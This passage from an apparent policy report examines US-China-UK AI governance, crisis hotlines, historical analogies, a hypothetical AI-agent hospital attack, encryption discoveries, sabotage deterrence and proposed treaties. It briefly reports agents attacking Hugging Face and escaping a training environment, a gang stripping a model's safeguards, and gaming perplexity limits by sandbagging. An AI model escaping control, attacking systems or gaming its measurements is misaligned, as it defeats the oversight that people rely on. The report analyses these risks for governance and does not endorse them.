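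A lead also reduces risk only if somebody uses it for safety. Several closely matched American companies hold the lead over China, and none of them can spend six months on extra tests without expecting an American competitor to overtake it. The US government could give them all that time by making them slow down together. But Trump fears that rules would put the United States behind China, and a government that thinks this way may try to extend any lead instead of using it for safety.

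## What happens in a crisis if governments are not talking?

If governments are not talking, an AI accident or crime can become a much larger disaster. A warning may come too late for people to protect themselves, officials may mistake the event for a deliberate attack, or a fault may spread through shared systems while each country works on it alone. Each of these failures has happened with other technologies.

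### Late warnings

On 26 April 1986, a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in Soviet Ukraine. The Soviet government did not warn other countries. Two days later, fallout on a worker's shoes set off a radiation alarm at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, more than 1,000 kilometres away. When Swedish diplomats asked Moscow about an accident, officials at first said they knew of none. Soviet television announced the accident that evening, nearly 68 hours after the explosion.

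The delay mattered because the reactor had released radioactive iodine, which collects in the thyroid gland. Ordinary iodine can block it, but works best if taken before exposure or soon after. Poland began giving iodine to children on 29 April and reached more than 10 million of them within days. The Soviet government's silence harmed its own citizens most. Many children in Belarus, Ukraine and western Russia went on drinking contaminated milk, and by 2005 doctors had found more than 6,000 thyroid cancers in people who had been under 18 at the time. UN scientists attributed a large share of these cancers to the milk.

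Five months after the explosion, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, and the Soviet Union signed it on the first day. If an accident could send a significant amount of radioactive material across a border, the country responsible must notify the countries at risk "forthwith" and tell them when and where it happened. But the country responsible judges whether the accident is serious enough to report, and it faces no penalty for staying silent. In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium, which scientists traced to the southern Urals. Russia denied being the source, even though the amounts were harmless. Europeans at least knew that something had happened, but an escaped AI system might leave nothing so easy to measure.

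The rules for disease are stricter on timing. Under the International Health Regulations, a government must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of judging that an outbreak may be an international emergency. Governments adopted this version in 2005, after China concealed the extent of the SARS epidemic.

Whether China followed the rules in December 2019 is disputed. Wuhan's health commission published a notice about unexplained pneumonia on 31 December. China says it informed the WHO promptly, but the WHO says its Beijing office found the notice on the commission's website, asked for details on 1 January and received them on 3 January. Chinese laboratories had sequenced the virus's genome more than a week before a Shanghai team published it on 11 January. Officials did not confirm until 20 January that people were infecting each other.

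In *Nature* in 2020, Lai, Ruktanonchai and colleagues used a model to estimate that China would have had 66% fewer Covid-19 cases by the end of February if it had brought in its controls a week earlier. But an earlier warning would not necessarily have led to earlier controls. The WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January 2020, yet an independent panel later called that February "a lost month" because so many governments waited to see what would happen. A prompt warning about an AI system would likewise be wasted on a hospital with no plan for disconnecting its computers.

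### When a crime or an accident looks like an attack

In February 1998, while the United States was preparing to bomb Iraq, hackers broke into American military computers. Some of the traffic came through an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates, and senior officials suspected the Iraqi government. The hackers turned out to be two Californian teenagers and a young Israeli who had been coaching them.

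AI makes this kind of mistake easier to make. A spy, a criminal and a runaway AI agent could all use the same downloaded model, and would leave similar traces. Skill is also a weaker clue than it was, because an attack that once needed a government's best hackers may now need only a good model. Attackers can also plant false evidence. Russian military hackers disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea with software they had made to look North Korean.

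Officials tend to interpret unclear evidence to fit what they already expect. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said in the autumn of 2026 that China was "highly likely" to use AI frequently for hacking by 2028. Global Times' *China expresses ‘serious concern’ over UK's unfounded ‘cyber challenge’ claims* (2026) quotes the Chinese foreign ministry's reply that Britain was pouring the "new wine" of suppressing China's AI into the "old bottle" of cyber attacks. If a Chinese company's AI agent broke into a British network by accident, British officials might think the forecast was coming true, and Chinese officials might dismiss any question about it as another smear. A private line would at least let the British ask before ministers on either side had taken a public position.

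A warning also has to reach the right people. Norway told Russia in advance about a research rocket it launched in January 1995, but nobody passed the message to the Russian radar crews. They thought the rocket might be an American missile, and President Yeltsin had activated his nuclear briefcase before it became clear that the rocket was heading away from Russia. Officials who communicate regularly are more likely to find such faults in time. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) therefore calls for Washington and Beijing to develop "a habit of talking".

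### Faults that spread faster than governments respond

On 27 June 2017 Russian military hackers attacked Ukraine through M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many Ukrainian companies used for their taxes. The hackers had taken over the program's update server, so customers received a destructive program, later called NotPetya, from a supplier they trusted. NotPetya then spread between computers using stolen passwords and the same Windows flaw that WannaCry had used. It brought down one large Ukrainian bank's network in 45 seconds.

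NotPetya spread abroad through the internal networks of multinational companies with offices in Ukraine. It even reached the Russian oil company Rosneft. The Danish shipping company Maersk had to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers. The White House estimated the total damage at more than $10 billion.

Russia launched NotPetya on purpose, so better communication would not have prevented it, but information did help to limit the damage. On the first day, the security researcher Amit Serper found that NotPetya would not run on a computer that already had a file called "perfc" in its Windows folder. Anyone who heard this in time could create the file in seconds. Britain and the United States did not publicly blame Russia until February 2018, almost eight months later, and Russia denied responsibility. Governments that share technical details immediately can therefore protect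 each other long before they agree on who is responsible.

In finance, a country can make things worse by acting alone. German regulators closed a failing bank, Herstatt, at the end of the working day on 26 June 1974. It was still morning in New York, and banks that had already paid Herstatt in German marks did not get the dollars they were owed in return. The leading central banks responded by creating a permanent committee on banking supervision. Payments could fail in a similar way if banks in several countries relied on the same faulty AI model. A regulator that ordered its banks to switch the model off without telling anyone could leave payments half finished elsewhere, and automated trading could spread the losses within minutes.

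### A hypothetical attack on British hospitals

The following case is invented. A criminal gang, acting without the Chinese government's involvement, downloads a Chinese open-weight model, strips out its safeguards and runs it as a team of hacking agents on rented servers in Malaysia. The agents find a previously unknown flaw in software that hospital staff use to log in from home. One winter night, they lock the patient records of 12 British hospitals.

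Much of this is already possible. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) warns that "tech on the cheap" has left British organisations exposed to AI that can find and exploit old weaknesses. In June 2024 criminals attacked a company that tests blood for London hospitals, forcing the hospitals to postpone more than 10,000 appointments. The disruption contributed to a patient's death.

The table compares a night when London and Beijing have no crisis channel with a night when they have the kind of hotline Britain wants. All times are for London, eight hours behind Beijing and Kuala Lumpur.

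| Time | What happens | Without a channel | With a channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 02:00 | The agents lock the records, and ambulances have to go elsewhere | London knows only that computers are failing. Beijing and Washington know nothing | The same |
| 05:00 | British analysts trace the attack to Malaysia and recognise the Chinese model | London cannot tell whether criminals or the Chinese state are responsible, and nor can Washington | London sends Beijing the server addresses and asks for help. A duty officer acknowledges the message within minutes |
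| 08:00 | A ransom note appears, and the press reports an attack by "Chinese AI" | Beijing learns of the attack from the news and denies involvement. London would have expected a denial in any case | Beijing reports the same attack on two Chinese hospitals. The model's developer explains how to recognise the agents' traffic |
| 11:00 | British ministers meet | They discuss retaliation while British agencies search Chinese networks for evidence. Beijing notices and suspects an attack | They treat the attack as a crime. London gives the technical details to hospitals, Washington and other allies |
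| 14:00 | Malaysian police act on a British request | The request has only just arrived, because investigators were concentrating on China | Police shut down the servers |
| 20:00 | Hospitals begin restoring their records | The servers are finally off, but each government still suspects the other | The two governments exchange what they know about the gang |

The ransom note does not settle who is responsible, because NotPetya, a state attack, also demanded a ransom. The attack on the two Chinese hospitals is better evidence than a denial that China was not responsible, because British analysts can compare the technical records from both countries. It is not proof, because a government that had planned the attack could have damaged two of its own hospitals as cover.

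In this example, the hotline saves perhaps six hours and may prevent a confrontation, but the 12 hospitals still lose their records. Malaysia's government is best placed to stop the attack, so Britain needs good contacts in Kuala Lumpur as well as Beijing. The hotline would make little difference if Beijing did not reply or the developer could not recognise its altered model.

### The encryption weaknesses of December 2026

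Encryption protects bank payments, private messages and software updates, and most countries use the same few methods. In 2026 researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of these methods while testing unreleased models. The companies told the US government first, and others found out in stages.

| When | Who learned | How |
|---|---|---|
| From the summer | The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes for the US government, and CAISI | The companies told them about their progress in private |
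| By 3 December, exact date unknown | Britain's NCSC | Its American partner told it through classified channels |
| 2 December | The public | The NSA and two other US agencies issued warnings |
| 3 December | Readers of Chinese state media | Xinhua reported the warnings |
| 5 December | The public | Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed their part in the discovery |

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) says the companies, including Google to a lesser extent, reported unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not cracked it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The government asked them to pause. Anthropic has held back such work since October, and Google almost stopped its own in November, according to *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Geo News.

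The public still does not know which methods are weak. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) withheld their techniques and the exact dates of the discoveries. They said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the new American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC's technology chief called the discovery new and valid but declined to name the algorithms. A foreign bank therefore knows that it should move to the new standards, but not which systems to change first.

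No contact with Beijing about the discovery is publicly known. Xinhua's *美政府呼吁升级加密系统以防AI破解* (杨, 2026) described two statements on the NSA's website. A day later, *NSA and Big Tech sound alarm over AI threat to encryption* (2026), from China's state broadcaster CGTN, covered the American companies' call for better encryption. Chinese officials may have learned more from spies or an undisclosed message. It is unclear whether the US-China channel would cover such a case, because a mathematical discovery is not obviously an "incident".

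There is good reason to keep the details from a rival, because anyone who knew them might be able to read the messages of people who have not yet upgraded, perhaps including messages recorded years ago. VandeHei reports that American intelligence officials fear China could steal the work for this purpose. But Chinese officials have a similar reason to distrust the NSA, which could be using the weaknesses against Chinese banks unaware of them. Washington could have sent Beijing its public warning a few hours early, with an assurance that the discovery came from tests rather than an attack. This would have revealed no secrets, though it would hardly have removed China's suspicion.

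The warnings caused confusion even without a hostile government to misread them. On 30 November Anthropic had published an unrelated theoretical attack on the newer standards. On 2 December the NSA urged the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their upgrades, while its joint statement with two other agencies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Britain took the same view (The News International, 2026, *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat*). Elon Musk wrote that "older protocols are no longer secure", which the agencies had not said (Segal, 2026, *What the NSA’s Post-Quantum Encryption Warning Really Means*). The price of bitcoin, which depends on encryption, fell sharply. By Saturday an American official was assuring reporters that "people don't need to hoard food" (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026, *The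 world is not ending*).

The NSA is considering whether to require security clearances for this kind of sensitive work and to demand a first look at important findings. Christopher Soghoian, a security expert, told Reuters this would fail because foreign companies would continue the work. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he said. A Chinese laboratory could make the next such discovery, and Beijing could then cite the American example to justify keeping quiet about it.

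### Could the threat of sabotage keep the peace?

Some strategists think rivals could restrain each other through threats even if they cannot agree on limits. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They argue that if one country tried to dominate the world by building superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project, because they would be in danger whether that country succeeded or lost control of the system. Since each country expects this, none makes the attempt. Hendrycks and colleagues believe the great powers are already roughly in this position.

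The sabotage could escalate. A government might begin by spying on the project, then secretly corrupt its training data or software so that the model turned out badly. If that failed, it could openly attack the data centre's power supply or cooling, and finally bomb the data centre itself. Unlike nuclear deterrence, which relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, MAIM requires a country to strike first, based on what it believes a rival is about to achieve.

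A government might not see the danger in time. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues that spies could miss a decisive breakthrough, especially a better algorithm that needs no new buildings, or could mistake ordinary research for a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that deterrence does not require perfect information, and that projects with vast data centres and many employees are hard to hide. They are probably right about the buildings, since Epoch AI could estimate the computing power at Horinger from satellite photographs, but such photographs do not show what the models inside are learning.

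Governments would also have to decide when to act. Hendrycks and colleagues focus on the point when AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves. AI already leads some of the research at Anthropic, and its share could rise a little every month, so there may be no clear moment when full automation begins. David Abecassis of MIRI argued in 2025 that the threshold should come earlier, because waiting for full automation could leave too little time to intervene. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence has often worked without an exact threshold, because uncertainty can make a country cautious, and that governments can clarify their thresholds by talking.

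The most serious objection is that sabotage could lead to war, a danger that Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND raised in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). A country that expected an attack might also hide its work or hurry to finish it, which would add to the pressures of an ordinary race. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to make the steps of escalation clear to each other, so that none mistakes limited sabotage for the start of a war. They also propose building data centres far from cities, where an attack would kill fewer people.

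Stuxnet, a computer worm that the United States and Israel are widely believed to have built, wrecked about 1,000 of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2009 without starting a war. But Iran replaced them, and the worm spread to about 100,000 computers, many in other countries. Sabotaging an AI project might likewise delay it by only a few months, particularly if the developer kept copies of the model elsewhere.

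MAIM would be most dangerous between governments that were not talking. Large training runs sometimes fail because of faulty chips or software, and a country that expected sabotage might blame its rival and retaliate. The rival would then need a quick and believable way to deny sabotage.

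## What stronger agreements have been proposed?

Researchers, campaigners and AI companies have proposed agreements that range from shared safety tests to a ban on superintelligence. Unlike a hotline, which only helps governments talk once something has gone wrong, these agreements would affect what developers build and release. Neither the American nor the Chinese government is known to support any proposal that would limit its own companies' most advanced models.

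| Proposal | What it limits or shares | Who must join | What triggers action | Who enforces it | What a non-member could still do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising each other's tests | Test methods and results | Countries with capable testers | A developer wants to release a model | Each government, under its own laws | Release untested models outside the member countries |
| Red lines | Particular abilities or actions | Every country with frontier developers | A test or accident shows that a model has crossed a line | National regulators | Cross the line |
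| Inspectors like the IAEA's | Access to laboratories and data centres | The United States and China above all | A routine visit or a suspicion | Member governments, after a report by inspectors | Build without inspection |
| A laboratory like CERN | Computers, staff and findings | Enough rich countries to pay for it | Nothing, as the work is continuous | Members, who control funding and access | Carry on with its own research |
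| Compute cap | Large training runs and some research | The United States and China first, then nearly everyone | A training run reaches a set size | Members, through sanctions and finally by disrupting projects | Train with any chips it could get |
| Conditional commitments | Whatever the rivals agree to stop | The closest rivals | One side stops or resumes | Each side, by resuming | Catch up while the others wait |
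| Limits between companies | How capable models may become | All the leading developers | A model reaches the next threshold | Nobody named so far | Pass the limit and win customers |

### Accepting another country's tests

Under mutual recognition, a country accepts another's test result as if its own officials had done the test. A developer could have a model tested once in Shanghai and then sell it in Britain without repeating the test. Members of the international testing network do not have to accept each other's results.

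Such a system already exists for chemicals. Since 1981, OECD members have had to accept each other's safety data if the laboratory followed agreed methods and a government checked its work. Companies therefore don't have to repeat the same animal experiments in every country.

The system depends on trust in the other country's regulator. Foreign authorities had relied heavily on American approval of the Boeing 737 MAX airliner. When a second MAX crashed in March 2019, China grounded the aircraft two days before the United States did. A government that lost confidence in an AI test could ban the model just as quickly, but it could not disable copies people had already downloaded.

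All three governments have shown some interest in common testing. Washington expects to exchange testing methods with Beijing, Britain coordinates the testing network, and China's 2025 action plan calls for a widely recognised safety framework. OpenAI also wants "compatible international approaches to measuring capabilities" (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). A first agreement could cover hacking and weapons knowledge and leave out political content.

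### Red lines

A red line bans an AI ability or action, however useful it might be. Chinese and Western scientists signed up to five red lines in Beijing in 2024. In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates, called on governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026. Less than four weeks remain, and governments are not known to be negotiating a draft.

The most detailed proposals now concern recursive self-improvement. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants American law to include "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement", along with risk assessments, audits, evaluators inside the companies and a slower pace overall. Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, says that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement until it can be done safely.

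It is hard to tell from the companies' own plans where they would draw the line. The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want* noted that OpenAI had called for slowing frontier development when necessary in the same post that named "Build an automated AI researcher" as a goal. OpenAI says people would supervise such a researcher, so the two aims don't strictly contradict each other. But a rule that required only *some* human involvement would be easy to satisfy, because an engineer could approve a week of the AI's work with one click. A rule against any AI help with AI research would outlaw how every leading laboratory now works. A usable red line would have to specify which decisions people must make, such as approving each change to a model's training, and how much time they must have to review each one.

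China and Britain are closer to this proposal than the United States is, because China's TC260 and Britain's AISI both name AI self-improvement as a concern and the American action plan does not. None of the three governments has offered to make the proposed limit binding.

### Inspectors on the nuclear model

In 2023 Sam Altman suggested an international body for superintelligence modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. He returned to the idea in July 2026, when he also cited aviation safety rules and financial standards as models and said the new body could guard against "commercial pressures that can lead to unsafe racing" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). It is less clear who would direct it. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* argued that people around the world should decide democratically what AI may do, but conceded that the company didn't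 yet know how to organise that.

The IAEA was founded in 1957. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept IAEA inspections. In return, they can get help with civilian nuclear power. Inspectors measure nuclear material, install cameras and seals, and compare what they find with the government's records. If material is missing, the agency has no power to punish the country, but its board can refer the case to the UN Security Council.

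The treaty does not oblige the five countries it recognises as nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) to accept these inspections, though each allows some voluntarily. An exact copy for AI would therefore exempt the two countries that build most frontier models. Both could also veto any Security Council penalty against themselves. An AI agency would have to begin by inspecting American and Chinese laboratories, and find another way to respond to violations.

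Inspectors can also miss what a government does not declare. Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme in the 1980s while the IAEA was inspecting its declared sites. After the 1991 Gulf War exposed the programme, the agency asked for wider powers, and many countries have since granted them.

Companies have begun to accept something similar from private evaluators. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, compares evaluators who work inside an AI company to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. The White House has not required companies to accept such evaluators. Instead, in September 2026 President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes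 its terms as telling companies to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves.

An international inspectorate has little chance under the current US administration, which rejects global governance. Burnham wants independent experts inside laboratories, which is compatible with an inspectorate. In 2023 China supported UN discussions about an international institution to govern AI, but it has not offered to let foreign inspectors into its companies.

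### A joint laboratory

CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, began in 1954 because no European country wanted to pay for the largest machines alone. Its founding convention excludes military work and requires it to publish its results. American and Soviet physicists worked there during the Cold War.

The term "CERN for AI" covers two different proposals. One is a shared centre for safety research, where scientists from many countries could study powerful models on computers that no university can afford. The other is a laboratory that would be the only place in the world allowed to build the most capable models. The shared centre could open with a few willing members, but the exclusive laboratory would need an enforced ban on frontier development everywhere else.

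An AI laboratory would find it hard to copy CERN's openness. It could safely publish a method for detecting deception in a model, but not the weights of a model that can design a pathogen. It would also be competing for staff with some of the richest companies in the world, whereas particle physicists had little that companies wanted to sell.

The United States and China already belong to one joint project of this kind, the ITER fusion reactor in France, with the EU, India, Japan, Russia and South Korea. They signed the agreement in 2006, long before anyone expected to make money from fusion. ITER is many years behind schedule. A reactor project can tolerate that delay, but an AI laboratory that far behind would be irrelevant.

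The clearest official interest has come from Europe, where Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, has proposed pooling European AI research along the lines of CERN. Xi has offered Britain joint research on AI, though not in a shared institution. American politicians are more wary of scientific work with China, and since 2011 Congress has largely barred NASA from working directly with the Chinese government.

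### A cap on training compute

The most complete draft treaty is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025. It would halt progress towards superintelligence until developers can build it safely, which the researchers think could take decades. People could keep using existing AI models.

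| Compute used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Forbidden |

The upper limit on training compute is a tenth of the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk, and about a quarter of what was used to train DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025. Scher and colleagues chose a low number because nobody knows how much compute it would take to train a dangerous model, and setting the limit too high could be fatal. They also encourage specialised systems, such as self-driving cars.

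The treaty would require anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to keep the chips in a monitored building. At half their top speed, 16 H100s would need about two weeks to reach the lower threshold and four years to reach the upper one. Huawei's data centre at Horinger could reach the upper one in about seven hours. This is why the treaty would require governments to find existing chips as well as count new ones.

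A cap on compute would not be enough by itself, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over four years, a training run below the lower threshold, where no approval is needed, could produce a model as capable as one trained with 10^24 FLOP today. Some advances come suddenly, such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which saved about as much compute as two ordinary years of progress. The treaty would therefore also ban research that leads towards superintelligence. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute.

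The United States and China would lead an executive council, which other powerful countries could join later. If the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If only those two countries paused, developers elsewhere might catch up in a couple of years. Members would therefore deny chips and chip-making equipment to countries that stayed out. They would respond to violations with diplomacy and sanctions. If those failed, they could disrupt a project directly, possibly through the kind of sabotage that MAIM relies on.

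Scher and colleagues admit that the treaty would mean giving up useful AI and the American lead, hurting financial markets and risking leaks of secrets to inspectors. Governments could also abuse powers to track chips and researchers. They argue that continuing the race would be worse, because many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10%, and no other industry is allowed to take such a risk.

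Amodei, by contrast, thinks that stopping is "both infeasible and undesirable" and wants to slow down instead. He argues that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great and that developers can make the technology safe. The dispute is largely about whether AI can help to solve the problem it creates. OpenAI hopes that AI systems doing research under supervision will make each generation of models safer than the last. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may not be clever enough to do this, and that more capable ones may not be trustworthy enough. No experiment has settled this, because nobody has yet had to align a system much more capable than people.

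The draft is also dated. It controls training but mostly doesn't restrict the use of existing models, and its drafters warned that this would fail once a model could automate much of AI development. A year later, AI was leading about a quarter of research and development at Anthropic. A treaty signed now would probably also have to limit how companies run their best models, which would require much more intrusive checks.

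No government has adopted the proposal, and MIRI's researchers accept that the political will does not exist. They suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building and adding restrictions in stages. The United States and China have agreed to a dialogue and an incident channel, which is a small step in that direction, but neither government has described them as the start of a ban.

### Stopping only if the other side stops

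A conditional commitment is a promise to hold back for as long as a rival does. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a country that holds back unconditionally gets 0 if its rival races. With a conditional commitment, it would start racing as soon as it saw the rival do so, and would end up with close to 2. If both countries make the promise and keep it, each gets 8. The promise protects a country only if it notices cheating quickly, since a rival that trained in secret for six months would gain a six-month lead.

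In November 1958 Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons, each on the understanding that the others would do the same. They had no treaty and no inspectors, but they could detect most large explosions from abroad. France had made no such promise and exploded its first bomb in February 1960. The moratorium lasted until 1 September 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing, and the United States followed two weeks later. In 1963 the same three countries signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. China refused to join and tested its first bomb the next year.

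A treaty can also include the condition in its text. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, could take effect only once countries responsible for at least two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals it restricted had joined, so early members knew they would not have to act alone. An AI treaty could likewise take effect only once it covered, say, 90% of the world's advanced chips.

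In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools that would make a joint slowdown possible (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused training after its agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI paused again in September, after an agent escaped from a training environment. In November Anthropic said it would delay the first stage of training for its next models by at least six weeks. Companies will sometimes stop before their rivals do, but none of these pauses is known to have lasted long enough for the company to lose its place at the front.

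No government has publicly offered a conditional pause on AI. Such an offer would address Trump's complaint that rules would leave the United States behind, because American companies could resume whenever China did. China has sought reciprocal promises on nuclear weapons. It has long pledged not to use them first, and has asked the other nuclear powers to promise each other the same. They have not agreed, partly because no inspector can verify a promise about what a leader would do in a war.

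### Limits agreed between companies

On 30 November 2026 Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues for limiting AI while continuing to build it. They worry that even a well-behaved system could become too far beyond human understanding for anyone to control. The limits could rise as safety methods improve, but a company would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before exceeding each one.

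They would measure progress partly by perplexity. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested this a week earlier. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a model reads a passage one word at a time and always gives the correct next word a probability of 1/8, its perplexity is 8, as if it were choosing blindly among eight words. A better model that always gives the correct word a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called loss, and lower is better for both.

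Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss figures on 4 December and offered to work with OpenAI on shared measures. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, considers loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit:

- It misses much of what makes a model capable. Loss describes the model after the first stage of training. In a second stage, reinforcement learning, developers reward the model for good results and teach it to write code and solve scientific problems.
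- Companies could game it. For example, a developer that wanted to stay under a limit could make a model predict the test passages badly without making it any less useful.
- It would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, because they could make a model more powerful that way without using up their allowance.

Pachocki concedes some of this, according to *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026). He accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses the gains models make by reasoning step by step. OpenAI also calculated its published figures on its own private code, so outsiders cannot check them.

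An agreement could also limit work on AI capabilities instead of the capabilities that result. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) propose restricting the compute that a company spends on making AI more capable, while letting it use the rest for safety research or serving customers. Because companies would be tempted to relabel their projects, the definition deliberately counts doubtful cases as capability work. This limit is harder to game than one based on perplexity, but someone would need to see how each company uses its computers.

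Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman did not say what the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what the penalty would be for breaking it. They say only that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what a model does. The best Chinese models are months behind the best American ones, so a limit that bound only American companies might not hold back frontier AI for long.

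Such an agreement could also be illegal. American antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they sell, because customers may then pay more or get a worse product. In September 2026 four chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI over an alleged agreement to slow AI down (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). They based the case on the companies' public statements (Stan, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, 2026). Amodei had written that coordinating the pace of development would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman had said OpenAI would not wait for one. The subscribers may find it hard to win, because companies can support the same idea in public without having made a deal.

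Regulators have reason to suspect competitors who agree to hold back a technology. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust any better than the law required. An agreement to build AI more slowly would be made for a better reason, but it would also protect the companies already in the lead.

The AI companies have asked for an exemption from antitrust law. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse and propose a different structure for safety talks. Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. The lawyer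 Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the dispute suggests. For instance, sharing a way to detect deceptive models is probably legally safe, but agreeing not to release new models before a set date is much riskier.

A law ordering every developer to slow down would avoid the problem, because the companies would be obeying the government instead of agreeing with each other. Amodei and Lehane both want binding federal rules, but the White House prefers voluntary ones. Neither Britain nor China has taken a public position on OpenAI's proposal.

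### What made earlier treaties work

Treaties on dangerous technologies have worked best when few people could make the technology, others could see them making it, users had alternatives, and governments agreed about its harms. AI only partly meets these conditions.

| | Nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons | Ozone-destroying chemicals | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few producers? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes for advanced chips, but anyone can copy an open model |
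| Visible activity? | Large plants and test explosions | Partly, with inspections | Yes, in the air | Large data centres, but not new algorithms |
| Substitutes? | Other weapons or a nuclear-armed ally | Other weapons | Other coolants and sprays | Specialised AI, for some uses |
| Shared picture of harm? | Yes, after Hiroshima | Yes, after the First World War | Yes, after 1985 | No |

The Montreal Protocol is the most successful of the three. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and two years later governments agreed to cut production of CFCs, the chemicals responsible. A few companies made most of the world's supply and could sell replacements. Members stopped buying CFCs from countries outside the treaty, so countries that stayed out would lose customers. A fund set up in 1990 helped poorer countries pay for the change, and China joined the next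 year. Every member of the UN now belongs. When somebody began producing a banned CFC again in the 2010s, scientists detected it in the air and traced much of it to eastern China, and emissions then fell. An AI treaty could copy the trade rules and the fund, but air monitoring cannot detect a secret training run.

Chemical weapons are more like AI because many of their ingredients have civilian uses. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, member countries including the United States and China already let foreign inspectors into private chemical plants. By July 2023 members had destroyed all the stocks they had declared, but Syria had used chemical weapons after joining in 2013. Most armies could give up poison gas because other weapons served them better, but AI will be much harder to give up for generals who expect it to decide the next war.

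The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty limited the spread of weapons better than it limited the arms race. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Only nine have them today. But the United States and the Soviet Union kept building warheads for years after they signed, and by the mid-1980s the world had more than 60,000. Washington and Beijing may likewise find it easier to agree on keeping dangerous AI from others than on limiting their own.

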